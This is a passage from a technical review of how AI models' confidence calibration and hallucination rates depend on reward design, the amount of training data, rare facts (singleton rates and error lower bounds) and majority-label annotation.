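A calibration reward can also help when information is missing, provided the grader has the answer. Damani and colleagues removed the relevant paragraphs from questions in their HotpotQA training set. The correct answers stayed the same but became much harder to find, so the model could learn to report low confidence. A developer could similarly train a model on dosing questions about dogs whose weights are given only to the grader. The model would learn that its guesses at the dose were usually wrong, but it would not learn to ask for the weight, because the reward gives no credit for asking.

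Ambiguous wording raises the same problem. Suppose again that 55% of people asking for the capital of Georgia mean the country, but that the grader knows which one each person meant. Under RLCR, a model that answers "Tbilisi" with 55% confidence earns 0.55² ≈ 0.30 on average. A request for clarification contains no correct answer, so it earns at most 0. The reward therefore favours a calibrated guess over the more useful question. More generally, an honest guess with confidence p earns p² on average, which is never below zero, so RLCR never makes abstention better than an honest guess. A developer can apply a cut-off to the confidence figures that RLCR produces, but must still decide what the model should do below that cut-off.

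Where competent people disagree, the same reward can teach a model to report the disagreement or to ignore it, depending on the labels. For the lesion that 70% of specialists would call malignant, if the answer key contains only the majority label, "malignant" is always correct, and a model that can predict the majority does best by reporting 100%. If the grader instead uses a randomly chosen specialist's opinion each time, reporting 70% earns 0.49 on average and reporting 100% earns 0.40.

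Ibrahim and Zaki's results suggest that good calibration against a single label doesn't make a model sensitive to disagreement. In one task, six models, including the three well-calibrated Claude models, judged the politeness of 498 requests, each of which five people had rated from 1 to 25. The researchers compared the spread of these ratings with the models' stated confidence. If the models recognised contested cases, they should have been less confident where the ratings were more spread out, but none showed this pattern. The correlations between spread and confidence were all between 0.03 and 0.14. Only those for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 were statistically significant, and these two models were slightly more confident where people disagreed more. This was the only task with individual ratings, so the models might do better on other kinds of disagreement.

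## Experiments that change the amount of training data

The experiments with different rewards kept the pretraining data fixed. The best way to isolate the effect of the amount of data is to train a separate model from scratch on each amount. This takes a lot of compute, so researchers tend to do it with image classifiers or very small language models. Testing checkpoints from one long training run takes less compute, but the learning rate also changes during the run, which could affect the results.

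An experiment that trains separate models can test the number of distinct examples or the length of training, and the two may have different effects. Suppose a developer has trained a classifier on 100 million images, showing it each image once, and wants to know how it would have turned out with 10 million. She could show a new model 10 million images once each, but its training would also be ten times shorter. Or she could keep the length of training the same, but the model would then see every image ten times.

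### Image classifiers

In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that modern image classifiers were poorly calibrated and that larger ones tended to be worse. This raised the worry that models were becoming less calibrated as they became more accurate. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues tested 180 newer and older models in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) and found that several of the most accurate recent families were also well calibrated.

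To see whether data explained this, they looked at BiT, a family of classifiers that Google pretrained on one of three labelled image collections, containing 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. More pretraining data made the models more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration. A small BiT model had an ECE of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 with the three collections, and a larger one had 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236.

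These figures describe the models after temperature scaling, a correction that uses a single number, fitted on held-out images, to make all of a model's confidences more or less extreme. This removes general overconfidence or underconfidence, so the figures show only the remaining miscalibration.

The models in this comparison also differed in how long they had trained. Minderer and colleagues therefore pretrained more BiT models on subsets of the two larger collections. They first varied the number of images with the number of training steps fixed, then did the reverse. They trained a separate model for each condition, with a complete learning-rate schedule. The number of images had little consistent effect on calibration error, but longer pretraining made the models more accurate and slightly worse calibrated.

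The gain in accuracy usually outweighed the loss of calibration. In one test by Minderer and colleagues, a user could accept a model's prediction and risk an error, or reject it for a fixed penalty. The longer-trained version of the larger BiT model was wrong on 17.6% of images, compared with 23.2% for the shorter-trained version, but its ECE was 0.028 instead of 0.019. Its total penalty was still lower in most of the settings they tried.

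This experiment separates the amount of data from the length of training, which is rare, but its results may not carry over to language models. Every model was fine-tuned in the same way on ImageNet, and that last stage may have largely determined its calibration. The theory of Błasiok and colleagues gives a reason to expect this. More data helps calibration mainly by preventing a network from memorising its training labels, and extra pretraining images do not add any labels to the fine-tuning set.

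### Checkpoints of language models

Pythia is a set of language models built for research on training, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All were trained on the same text in the same order, and the developers published 154 checkpoints of each. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, used Pythia to study model size and amount of training separately. They compared the eight finished models, then followed the 1.4-billion-parameter model from step 256 to step 143,000, by which point it had been trained on about 300 billion tokens.

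They tested the model on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage (a rough test of factual knowledge), and answering multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark.

For ordinary text, calibration improved very early and then levelled off, while accuracy kept rising. A model can therefore be well calibrated while it still has a lot to learn, as the argument from local loss optimality predicts. Training had a stronger effect on the factual test. In the first thousand steps, the model got almost nothing right at any confidence level, and both accuracy and calibration improved later.

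On the exam questions, calibration improved during most of the run, although the model's accuracy remained only slightly better than chance. This is possible because a model that guesses among four options is calibrated if its confidence is about 25%. Suppose a model gets 26% of the questions right throughout, but its average confidence falls from 45% to 30%. Its ECE could fall from about 0.19 to 0.04 even if it learned nothing about which answers were right. Zhu and colleagues found something similar when they compared model sizes: larger models were no better at the questions but had lower confidence. They took this as a sign that the larger models were more aware of their own limits. A more modest interpretation is that these models had learned to be unsure about this kind of question in general.

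At the final checkpoint, the ECE on the exam questions rose again. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model may have started to overfit, but they call this a simple hypothesis. One increase in one model is hard to interpret, especially because the learning rate was also changing.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training*, trained small models on strings generated by artificial grammars. Calibration also improved during training here, with the ECE of the next-token predictions falling as the number of steps increased. Some of the models were trained with labels showing which grammar rules had produced a string, but this made no significant difference to calibration when the test strings came without labels. This experiment also followed models through a training run, so it can't separate the effect of the amount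 of data from that of the length of training or the learning rate.

### Small language models trained on different amounts of text

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They tested 45 public checkpoints by fitting a correction to each model's predictions on some texts and measuring how much it lowered log loss on others. The simplest correction, which changed only the probability of the most likely token and how much was left for the rest, lowered the loss by less than 0.05%. More flexible corrections, which could adjust the whole distribution, lowered it by less than 0.34%. The team also measured the ECE of 23 Pythia and Qwen models on next-token prediction and found values between 0.4 and 1.7 percentage points.

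A small gain from recalibration does not prove that the calibration error is small, because a better correction might have gained more. The corrections also use only the model's probabilities, not the text, so opposite errors on ambiguous and clear questions could cancel out.

To vary the amount of training text, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained their own models, which predict one byte at a time (roughly one character in English). They trained models of six sizes, each on four amounts of text, with the largest amount eight times the smallest. Each model trained at a constant learning rate. To get a finished model for each amount of text, the researchers copied the model at each of the four stopping points and finished training the copy while gradually lowering its learning rate. The original continued training at the constant rate.

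The table shows how much a flexible correction lowered the log loss of the individual models, in thousandths of a bit per byte. A higher number means the correction removed more miscalibration.

| Parameters | Least text | 2 times as much | 4 times as much | 8 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 million | 8.68 | 8.23 | 8.03 | 7.17 |
| 2.7 million | 4.34 | 3.47 | 4.15 | 4.38 |
| 6.3 million | 1.42 | 0.99 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
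| 21 million | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 50 million | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 170 million | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

Miscalibration did not change consistently with the amount of training text. From the least text to the most, it fell for four model sizes and rose for two, and only the smallest model improved at every step. Miscalibration differed much more between model sizes, but the researchers also trained the larger models on more text, in proportion to their number of parameters.

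Some entries in the table allow a fairer comparison because the models were trained on about the same amount of text. The 6.3-million-parameter model with the most text and the 50-million-parameter model with the least were both trained on about 1.26 billion bytes, with figures of 0.83 and 0.18. The 21-million-parameter model with the most text and the 170-million-parameter model with the least were both trained on about 4.2 billion bytes, with figures of 0.58 and 0.38. In both pairs the larger model was better calibrated. Two pairs are not much evidence, and the gap in the second pair is no bigger than some of the fluctuations in the table. But they suggest that model size matters more than the amount of text, at least for models this small.

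All of these errors are tiny. For the pooled predictions of models of the same size, the correction always recovered less than 1% of the estimated reducible loss. The models were also trained on little text by current standards. The largest amount in the table was 283 bytes per parameter, or around 70 tokens, whereas Google trained the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on about 2,000 tokens per parameter. The experiment therefore can't show how training a small model on that much text affects calibration.

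### Why agreement between models is not enough

Researchers also study whether a model has had enough data by training several copies of it. If copies with different random starting points make different predictions, the data do not determine what the model should predict. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured this disagreement by pooling the copies' predictions. They averaged the log probabilities, rescaled them so that the probabilities add up to 1, and compared the log loss of the pool with the average log loss of the copies. The difference is zero if all the copies agree.

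In their byte-level models, disagreement changed little once the training text exceeded 25 bytes per parameter. It fell slowly as model size increased. According to the power laws they fitted across their own models and the public ones, a tenfold increase in parameters would reduce disagreement by between about 17% and 37%.

Models can agree and still be wrong, so low disagreement between them does not show that they have little left to learn. Suppose a certain word follows a phrase 70% of the time. If one model gives the word a probability of 50% and another gives it 85%, their average log loss is 0.077 higher than that of a perfect predictor. Pooling their predictions gives about 70%, which removes almost all of the excess. If both models give the word 90%, they agree perfectly, but their excess loss is 0.154 and pooling does not reduce it.

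Models share errors when their common design is too limited to represent the true pattern, or when they were trained on the same misleading data. For example, if ten models learned from labels that recorded only the majority opinion, they might all be nearly certain that a disputed lesion was malignant. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues divide the excess loss into a visible part, which pooling removes, and an invisible part, which remains. For public models that differ only in their random seed, the visible part was about 5% to 15% of the excess loss. These figures use the highest estimate of the irreducible loss in the researchers' range, and a lower estimate would make the visible share smaller.

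Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, found a clearer effect of data. They trained image classifiers on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small images, and tested each on a fixed set. They measured how much predictions disagreed, either between several networks or between repeated predictions from one network with parts of it randomly switched off. Disagreement usually fell along a power law as the training set grew, but it rose when they used a training method that favours solutions insensitive to small changes in the network.

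In contrast, when Rosso and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Phi-2 on larger and larger subsets of two datasets, its uncertainty stayed flat. They think the huge amount of text it was pretrained on outweighed the much smaller fine-tuning sets.

The way they measured uncertainty may also explain the result. They considered only variations in a LoRA adapter attached to a single pretrained model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that models with a shared training history disagree much less than independent ones. According to their fitted law, two models that share the first half of their training disagree about 63% less than they otherwise would. Training only adapters on a late checkpoint produced two to four times less disagreement than continuing to train the whole network from that checkpoint. A method based on adapters could therefore miss most of the uncertainty, whether or not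 that uncertainty changed with the amount of data.

Rosso and colleagues' results also call for caution about undecided cases. They estimated aleatoric uncertainty, which more data should not reduce, by averaging the entropy of the individual predictions. In various experiments this estimate fell as the training set grew, although the test images stayed the same, so it evidently reflected the model's confidence as well as any real ambiguity in the images. A lower estimate therefore doesn't mean that the images were less ambiguous than they had seemed, or that the model was better calibrated. The experiments did not measure calibration.

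### Whether confidence follows what a model learns

A model learns new facts and forgets others as it trains on more text. If its confidence reflects what it knows, it should become more confident about a question when it learns the answer and less confident when it forgets it. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, tested this on pretraining checkpoints from two open model families, Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Marin (8 billion). The Olmo checkpoints came from 40%, 50%, 90% and 100% of the way through pretraining. Between the first and last of these, the smaller Olmo model's training data grew from 2.37 to 5.93 trillion tokens, and its accuracy on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* rose from 72.1% to 78.6%.

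To measure a model's confidence, the researchers generated ten likely answers from it, merged those with the same meaning and took the total probability of the leading answer. They then calculated AUROC on all the questions, as is usual, and again on what they call a contrast set.

A contrast set contains only questions that one checkpoint gets right and another gets wrong. For two of the Marin checkpoints, the set contains 604 of the 4,998 *Jeopardy!* questions. The later checkpoint got 440 of them right, and the earlier one got the other 164 right. Every question appears twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. A confidence score that depended only on the question would be the same both times, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

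Exactly one of the two answers is right, so the confidences also need rescaling. If the first checkpoint has 80% confidence and the second 60%, Wang and colleagues calculate the chance that only the first is right, 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the chance that only the second is right, 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Dividing each by their sum gives rescaled confidences of 73% and 27%. This treats the two outcomes as independent, which they are not in general, but a correction fitted to the data gave similar results.

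The researchers compared the model's own confidence with that of an oracle. The oracle is an adapter trained to state confidence, using the checkpoints being tested but different questions. The table gives the AUROC for Marin on *Jeopardy!*, along with results for three simpler methods.

| Source of confidence | All questions | Contrast set |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.890 | 0.825 |
| The model's own answer probabilities | 0.886 | 0.760 |
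| An earlier checkpoint's confidence in its own answers | 0.831 | 0.500 |
| An earlier checkpoint's confidence in the later model's answers | 0.896 | 0.806 |
| A rule that always favours the later checkpoint | 0.549 | 0.735 |

Across all the questions, the model's own confidence was almost as good as the oracle's. It was clearly worse on the contrast set, so it didn't follow changes in knowledge as well as it could have. The gap was similar or larger for both Olmo models on *Jeopardy!*, but smaller on TriviaQA, where it ranged from 0.017 to 0.062.

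The third row shows why ordinary tests can miss this problem. Wang and colleagues reused an earlier checkpoint's confidence in its own answers as the confidence score for later checkpoints, without looking at the later checkpoints' answers. The AUROC was still 0.831. Most questions are either easy enough for every checkpoint to answer or too hard for any of them, so a score can get a high AUROC by reflecting only how hard each question is. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence depends on whether it has learned a particular fact.

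Question difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the model's own confidence scored well above 0.5 on the contrast set. Some of that score may reflect only that later checkpoints tend to be both more confident and more accurate, since a rule that always favours the later checkpoint scored 0.735. Wang and colleagues also used a measure that weights facts learned and facts forgotten equally, so that this rule does no better than chance. By this measure, the model was more confident in the right answer about 67% of the time, compared with 73% for the oracle.

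For Marin on *Jeopardy!*, an earlier checkpoint was better at judging the later checkpoints' answers than those checkpoints were themselves, with an AUROC of 0.806 on the contrast set. In the other five combinations of model and question set, the model's own confidence did better.

Wang and colleagues corrected the confidence scores using earlier checkpoints. This almost eliminated the ECE on the full set of questions but did not improve AUROC on the contrast set. A model can therefore look nearly perfectly calibrated even though its confidence is slow to respond to what it has learned.

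Another experiment suggests that useful signals of confidence develop during pretraining. An adapter trained on the smaller Olmo model after 10% of pretraining had an AUROC of 0.870 on the finished model, nearly as high as the 0.885 of an adapter trained on the finished model itself. But an adapter trained on the finished model scored only 0.671 on the 10% checkpoint. Wang and colleagues suggest that signals available early in training tend to persist, while others develop only later. If so, further training adds signals of what a model knows, though this comparison used only one training run of each adapter.

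None of these results show how calibration changes with the amount of training text. Wang and colleagues combined the results from several checkpoints, and the number of tokens between checkpoints is a poor guide to how much a model changed. Marin's accuracy on TriviaQA rose by only 1.4 percentage points over 6.3 trillion tokens, then by 7.7 points over the next 1.3 trillion. The type of text or the learning rate probably mattered more than the amount of text.

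### Undecided cases in these experiments

None of these studies measures whether models trained on more data abstain more often on undecided cases. Minderer and colleagues come closest, because they calculated the penalty for rejecting predictions after shorter and longer pretraining, but they scored the predictions for each ImageNet photograph against a single correct label. Wang and colleagues used questions with settled answers. When they checked 100 questions by hand, they found five for which other answers should also have counted as correct, and treated these as flaws in the dataset.

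Next-token prediction involves a kind of undecided case, since most passages have several reasonable continuations. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' corrections could adjust the whole distribution over these continuations but still gained little. This suggests that base models learn roughly how often people write each one, and don't need an enormous amount of text to do so. But the test averaged over about 90,000 predictions in ordinary prose, and very few of them would have concerned an ambiguous question or a disputed diagnosis.

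The contrast sets also suggest that models may be overconfident on ambiguous questions. If a model's confidence depends partly on how hard a question looks, the model may be confident when asked "What is the capital of Georgia?" because questions about capitals are usually easy, even though "Georgia" could mean the country or the US state.

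## Rare facts and why more data removes them slowly

More training text teaches a model more facts, so it has to guess or abstain on fewer questions. How quickly this happens depends on how many facts are rare. Statisticians have studied a very similar problem since the 1950s, and their results suggest that a corpus can grow much larger while the share of rare facts in it barely falls.

### Estimating what a sample leaves out

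In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating the chance that the next item from a source will be new. The estimate uses only the singletons, the items that occur exactly once in the sample:

chance that the next item is new ≈ number of singletons / number of items in the sample

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 sentences that each give somebody's birthday, and 200 of them are about people whom no other sentence mentions. The estimated chance that the next such sentence will be about a new person is 20%. This estimate treats a randomly chosen sentence from the 1,000 as if it were the next one. The person in it is new to the other 999 only if the sentence is one of those 200, which has a 200 in 1,000 chance. The method works for any distribution of items, and its typical error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for a sample of n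 items.

The estimate is a share of mentions, not of people. If the other 800 sentences were all about 40 celebrities, 83% of the people in the corpus would be singletons (200 of 240), but the singleton rate would still be 20%.

### How fast the singleton rate falls

Many things that people write about follow a power law, in which a few items are very common and a long tail of items is very rare. The item with rank i has a probability proportional to 1/i^α, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, use a classic result for such data. If α is above 1 and the supply of items is unlimited, the expected singleton rate after m draws is approximately

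C × m^(1/α − 1),

where C depends only on α.

A rough argument gives the same exponent. After m draws, an item with probability p has appeared about m × p times, so most singletons are items for which m × p is close to 1. Under the power law, these items have ranks around m^(1/α), and their number also grows as m^(1/α). The number of singletons divided by the number of draws therefore scales as m^(1/α − 1).

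| α | Exponent | Fall in the singleton rate with 10 times more data | Data needed to halve the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | −0.09 | 19% | 2,048 times as much |
| 1.25 | −0.20 | 37% | 32 times as much |
| 1.5 | −0.33 | 54% | 8 times as much |
| 2 | −0.50 | 68% | 4 times as much |

With α at 1.1, collecting ten times more text lowers the singleton rate by less than a fifth. The number of singletons rises about eightfold, because the larger corpus repeats many of the old singletons but adds even more new ones. If 1 million mentions included 200,000 singletons (20%), 10 million would include about 1.6 million (16%).

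Real collections are finite, and in Cao and colleagues' simulations the law held only until the sample was about a third as large as the number of possible items. Training text soon covers all the world's capital cities, but obituaries and town meeting minutes keep adding new facts. The law also assumes independent draws, but developers select their text and delete duplicates. If five websites carry the same obituary, removing the copies can turn a repeated fact into a singleton.

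### A lower bound on errors

A base model can't know an arbitrary fact that its training text doesn't contain. If it has to complete a sentence about the birthday of someone it has never encountered, it has no reason to prefer any of the 365 possible dates, ignoring leap years. Next-token training favours giving each date a probability of 1/365, because this minimises the expected log loss, at 5.90. Putting 50% on one date and spreading the rest evenly would raise the expected loss to 6.57.

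The resulting model is calibrated, because it gives each date a probability of 0.27% and each date is right 0.27% of the time. But a date it generates will be wrong 99.7% of the time.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this into a general lower bound on errors. They make six assumptions:

1. The training documents are independent draws from a source that does not change, and each contains at most one fact, such as one person's birthday.
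2. Every statement in the training text is true.
3. Plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones.
4. The facts are arbitrary. Once the model has seen the training text, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, so no pattern can help it guess.
5. The model generates statements without a prompt and has no separate option to abstain.
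6. The model is calibrated in a particular sense. If it generates each of a group of statements with probability z, the source also produces those statements with an average probability of z.

The first two assumptions make the model's task easier than it is in practice, so they don't weaken the conclusion much. The fourth matters most, and Kalai and Vempala also prove a version that relaxes it somewhat. The sixth can fail by degrees, and the bound includes a term for this. With a probability of at least 99%,

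error rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / plausible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents.

This formula doesn't suit the birthday example well, because the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound is uninformative unless the singleton rate is above 82%. It works better for facts with far more false alternatives, such as what somebody ate for lunch, where, when and why.

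Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove a version that suits birthdays and also allows for prompts and for "I don't know". For N training examples and a singleton rate s, it is

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where δ measures miscalibration. If s is 20% and N is 1 billion, the two middle terms take off about half a percentage point each, leaving 18.9% minus δ. They also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most about 20% here. The singleton rate is therefore very close to the best that a calibrated model can achieve.

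The bound implies nothing about other kinds of fact. Country capitals appear many times in the training text, so their singleton rate is essentially zero. Arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn, which violates the fourth assumption. References to books and articles should also have a low singleton rate, since authors, publishers and indexes all repeat them, but language models have been notorious for inventing them. A low singleton rate therefore does not guarantee a low error rate. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be responsible for the invented references.

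### Why abstaining escapes the bound

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, whatever the singleton rate. This is consistent with the theorem because of the δ term. In the birthday example, δ is the difference between the model and the training source in the total probability they give to a set of responses, namely those to which the model gives a probability above 1/364. If people write "I don't know" after 10% of birthday questions, a model that always abstains gives that response 100% where the training source gives it 10%, so δ is 0.9. With a singleton rate of 20%, the bound is then below zero and doesn't exclude any error rate.

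Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful model of this kind in their earlier paper. It has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and it outputs "I don't know" for any question that neither can answer. They conclude that such errors are inevitable only for base models.

Adding examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text would not make a model abstain reliably, because a calibrated base model gives that response only as often as people do. If people give a date 90% of the time, about 90% of the model's responses about a person who does not appear in its training text will be wrong dates. To abstain reliably, the model must say "I don't know" more often than the people who wrote that text, and next-token training penalises that.

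Kalai and colleagues' inference that a well-behaved assistant should be poorly calibrated holds only in their sense of calibration, which concerns how often a model generates each statement. The model with the database could give 100% confidence to every answer it looks up and always be right, so its confidence would be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense. The base model's calibration doesn't prevent abstention either. It assigns each date a probability of 0.27%, which is the information Chow's rule requires, and a system that applied the rule would decline to answer. The errors come from sampling an answer regardless of how unlikely it is to be right.

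Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent errors, however. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. Under the third and fourth assumptions, a model that innovates will almost certainly make some errors, whether or not it is calibrated. A model that never innovates makes no errors, because all the training statements are true.

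Kalai and Vempala's second bound needed weaker assumptions, but one of its correction terms grew with the corpus and eventually made the bound useless. This left open the possibility that a large enough corpus would eliminate the errors. Das and Srivastava remove that dependence and prove that more data alone cannot eliminate errors in a model that still innovates. More data can reduce the share of facts missing from the corpus, but to eliminate errors the model must also stop inventing the facts that are still missing.

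In this framework, a model trained on Wikipedia makes an error whenever it generates a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if the statement is true. The result is reasonable for birthdays but doesn't apply to a model that correctly adds two numbers that never appeared together in its training data.

### Testing the link between singletons and errors

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experiments on how singletons, calibration and errors are related. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. The facts were film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They trained each model on 10,000 records and varied how often records were repeated, which changed the singleton rate without changing the amount of data.

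As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of the models' generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. An error rate of half the singleton rate is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also rose. Miao and Kearns found the same positive relationship when they fine-tuned larger language models on short biographies.

Miao and Kearns then repeated as little as 5% of the training examples. This made the models overconfident in the repeated facts and moved probability away from statements the models had never seen. Errors fell by up to 40% with no loss of accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. Miao and Kearns argue that developers should reconsider the common practice of removing all duplicates.

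This is good evidence that the composition of the data can matter more than its amount, but the repeated examples contained no new facts. The error rate was measured on text that the models generated freely, so a model could lower it by stating familiar facts more often. That would be little help to someone asking about a particular village school.

### Slow improvement in generated text

Cao and colleagues used the singleton law to study a different kind of calibration. A model is entropy calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates equals its log loss on human-written text, which means that its own text is as predictable to it, on average, as human text is. If the entropy is too high, the text tends to become incoherent, and if it is too low, the text becomes repetitive.

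Base models usually have too much entropy, and the excess grows as they generate more text. Each token a model generates becomes context for the next, so an odd token can lead to odder ones. In Cao and colleagues' simplified theory, the model generates normal text until it produces a token that appeared only once in training, and then its output deteriorates. The calibration error is then proportional to the singleton rate and should fall as slowly as that rate does.

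They compared this prediction with measurements from 19 base models in the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia families, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 passages from each of three datasets, writing up to 1,024 tokens. The table shows how calibration error changed with model size. An exponent of zero means no improvement, and a more negative exponent means faster improvement.

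| Dataset | α for word frequencies | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| CodeContests (programming solutions) | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Calibration improved faster for code than for ordinary text in both groups of models, as the theory predicts. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are not enough to confirm the theory. The prediction for WikiText also comes from an α below 1, where the formula for an unlimited vocabulary doesn't apply. They measured α for words, so extending the result to facts requires assuming that facts have a similarly heavy tail.

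Cao and colleagues point out that, with an exponent of −0.10, a tenfold reduction in calibration error would require 10 billion times more data, because (10^10)^(−0.10) = 0.1. This figure is inferred from experiments on model size, on the assumption that developers increase parameters and training text in proportion. All the Pythia models learned from the same text, so their results can't show the effect of more data.

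The figure is also very sensitive to the exponent. The same improvement would take about 50 million times more data with an exponent of −0.13, the newer models' value for ordinary text, but about 700 times more with −0.35, their value for code. The safe conclusion is that larger base models have at most slightly better entropy calibration when writing long passages of ordinary text.

Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families did better because their developers changed the mix of training text, especially by adding a late stage of less varied, higher-quality text. If so, the improvement came from the kind of data and not the amount. They could not check this because most of the developers have not published the details.

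These results are compatible with Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' finding that next-token predictions contain very little miscalibration, because that test used text written by people and the models never had to build on their own mistakes. When a model writes its own text, small errors at each step can accumulate over 1,000 tokens. A one-word answer is too short for this to happen, which may be why base models can be well calibrated on short factual questions and still drift when they write an essay.

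Developers can reduce the excess entropy without more data by making the model favour its more probable tokens or by training it to follow instructions. Both methods made the models worse at predicting human text. Cao and colleagues prove that this trade-off is avoidable in principle, but their procedure takes too much computation to be practical.

### Facts that the training text does contain

The theorems on singletons concern facts missing from the training text, but a model can also fail to learn a fact that is there. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, using training data whose contents they knew completely.

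They used a knowledge graph, a database of facts that each consist of a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "has track" and a song title. Each fact appeared once in the data. They trained language models with between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters on about 6.5 million or 65 million facts, then gave them a subject and a relation and checked the object they generated. Each result came from a separate training run with a complete learning-rate schedule, which avoids the problem with comparing checkpoints.

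With model size and the number of passes through the data fixed, the models trained on more facts had a higher error rate on the facts they had seen. By contrast, more data usually lowers the loss on ordinary text. Hron and colleagues think the results differ because ordinary text repeats facts and contains patterns that a model can reuse. In the knowledge graph, learning the tracks on one album doesn't help a model learn the tracks on the next.

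The models with higher error rates may still have learned more facts. Suppose one model learns 95% of 6.5 million facts, and another of the same size learns 50% of 65 million. The second has a much higher error rate on its own training data, but it has learned about 32 million facts, compared with about 6 million for the first. A user who asked about facts from the whole collection would get more right answers from the second. The experiment shows that a model of fixed size learns a smaller share of a larger set, which makes it more important for the model to recognise what it has not learned.

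Repetition reduced the errors, but the models needed at least 20 passes through the data to get close to their lowest error rates. Developers at the time usually trained on their text only once or a few times. Even after many more passes over the smaller dataset, the largest model still got about 5% of the facts wrong. Always choosing the most probable token reduced this to about 1.5%, but the model then listed fewer of the correct objects when there were several, such as the tracks on an album.

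Every model was wrong at least half the time on facts that were not in the training data, and this error rate eventually rose with more passes over the data. Hron and colleagues also found that to get the error rate on training facts down to 5%, a model had to be about ten times larger than standard scaling laws recommend for that amount of data. They suggest that letting a model look facts up may be more efficient. For the village school, searching the county archive would be easier than collecting enough text to include 20 mentions of the school.

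Hron and colleagues then trained detectors to identify the models' errors. They report that, for a fixed training set, the errors of larger and longer-trained models were harder to detect. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of the flagged answers are wrong as the detector catches more of the errors.

This finding is less secure than it looks because the measure depends on how common errors are, although Hron and colleagues state that it does not. Suppose a detector catches 80% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 10% of right ones. If half of a model's answers are wrong, 89% of the flagged answers will be real errors. If only 5% are wrong, the figure drops to 30%, although the detector separates right from wrong answers equally well in both cases. Larger models made fewer errors, so their scores would have fallen even if their errors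 were just as easy to recognise. AUROC does not depend on the error rate, so it would have been a better test.

The models are also tiny by current standards, and the data had none of the repetition found in ordinary text. The experiment is best read as a controlled demonstration that the number of distinct facts and the number of repetitions can have opposite effects on the error rate, not as a forecast for frontier models.

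### Why undecided cases are a different problem

All this research assumes that each question has a settled answer. In Kalai and colleagues' theorem, every birthday question has one correct date, and the only difficulty is that the model may not have seen that date. More data helps by supplying it.

The question "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Georgia is both a country and a US state. Tbilisi and Atlanta both appear many times in the training text, though, so the singleton rate is zero and the theorem sets no minimum error rate. Disagreement breaks the theorem's assumption that all training statements are true, since two dermatologists may give the same lesion conflicting labels.

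Good's method estimates the chance that the next document will contain a new fact. It doesn't cover questions that nobody can answer, because no document will contain their answers. In OpenAI's summary of their work, Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are inherently unanswerable.

Rare facts matter to ambiguity in one way, because a model has to know of both places that share a name to recognise that the name is ambiguous. If one of them is a hamlet that the training text mentions only once, more text could help the model learn about it.

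## Labelled data on questions where people disagree

Labelled examples are the obvious way to show a model how much competent people disagree, but developers who collect several labels for an example usually keep only the one most annotators chose. This corrects careless mistakes, but on a disputed question it teaches the model to be more confident than the annotators' opinions justify.

### What majority labels teach

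Suppose a hospital has thousands of images of lesions that look alike to a model, and 70% of dermatologists would call each of them malignant. If each image gets one label, from a dermatologist chosen at random for that image, about 70% of the labels will be "malignant". With enough images, a model trained to minimise log loss will give "malignant" a probability of 70%. It will have learned the distribution of annotators' labels even though no image has more than one label.

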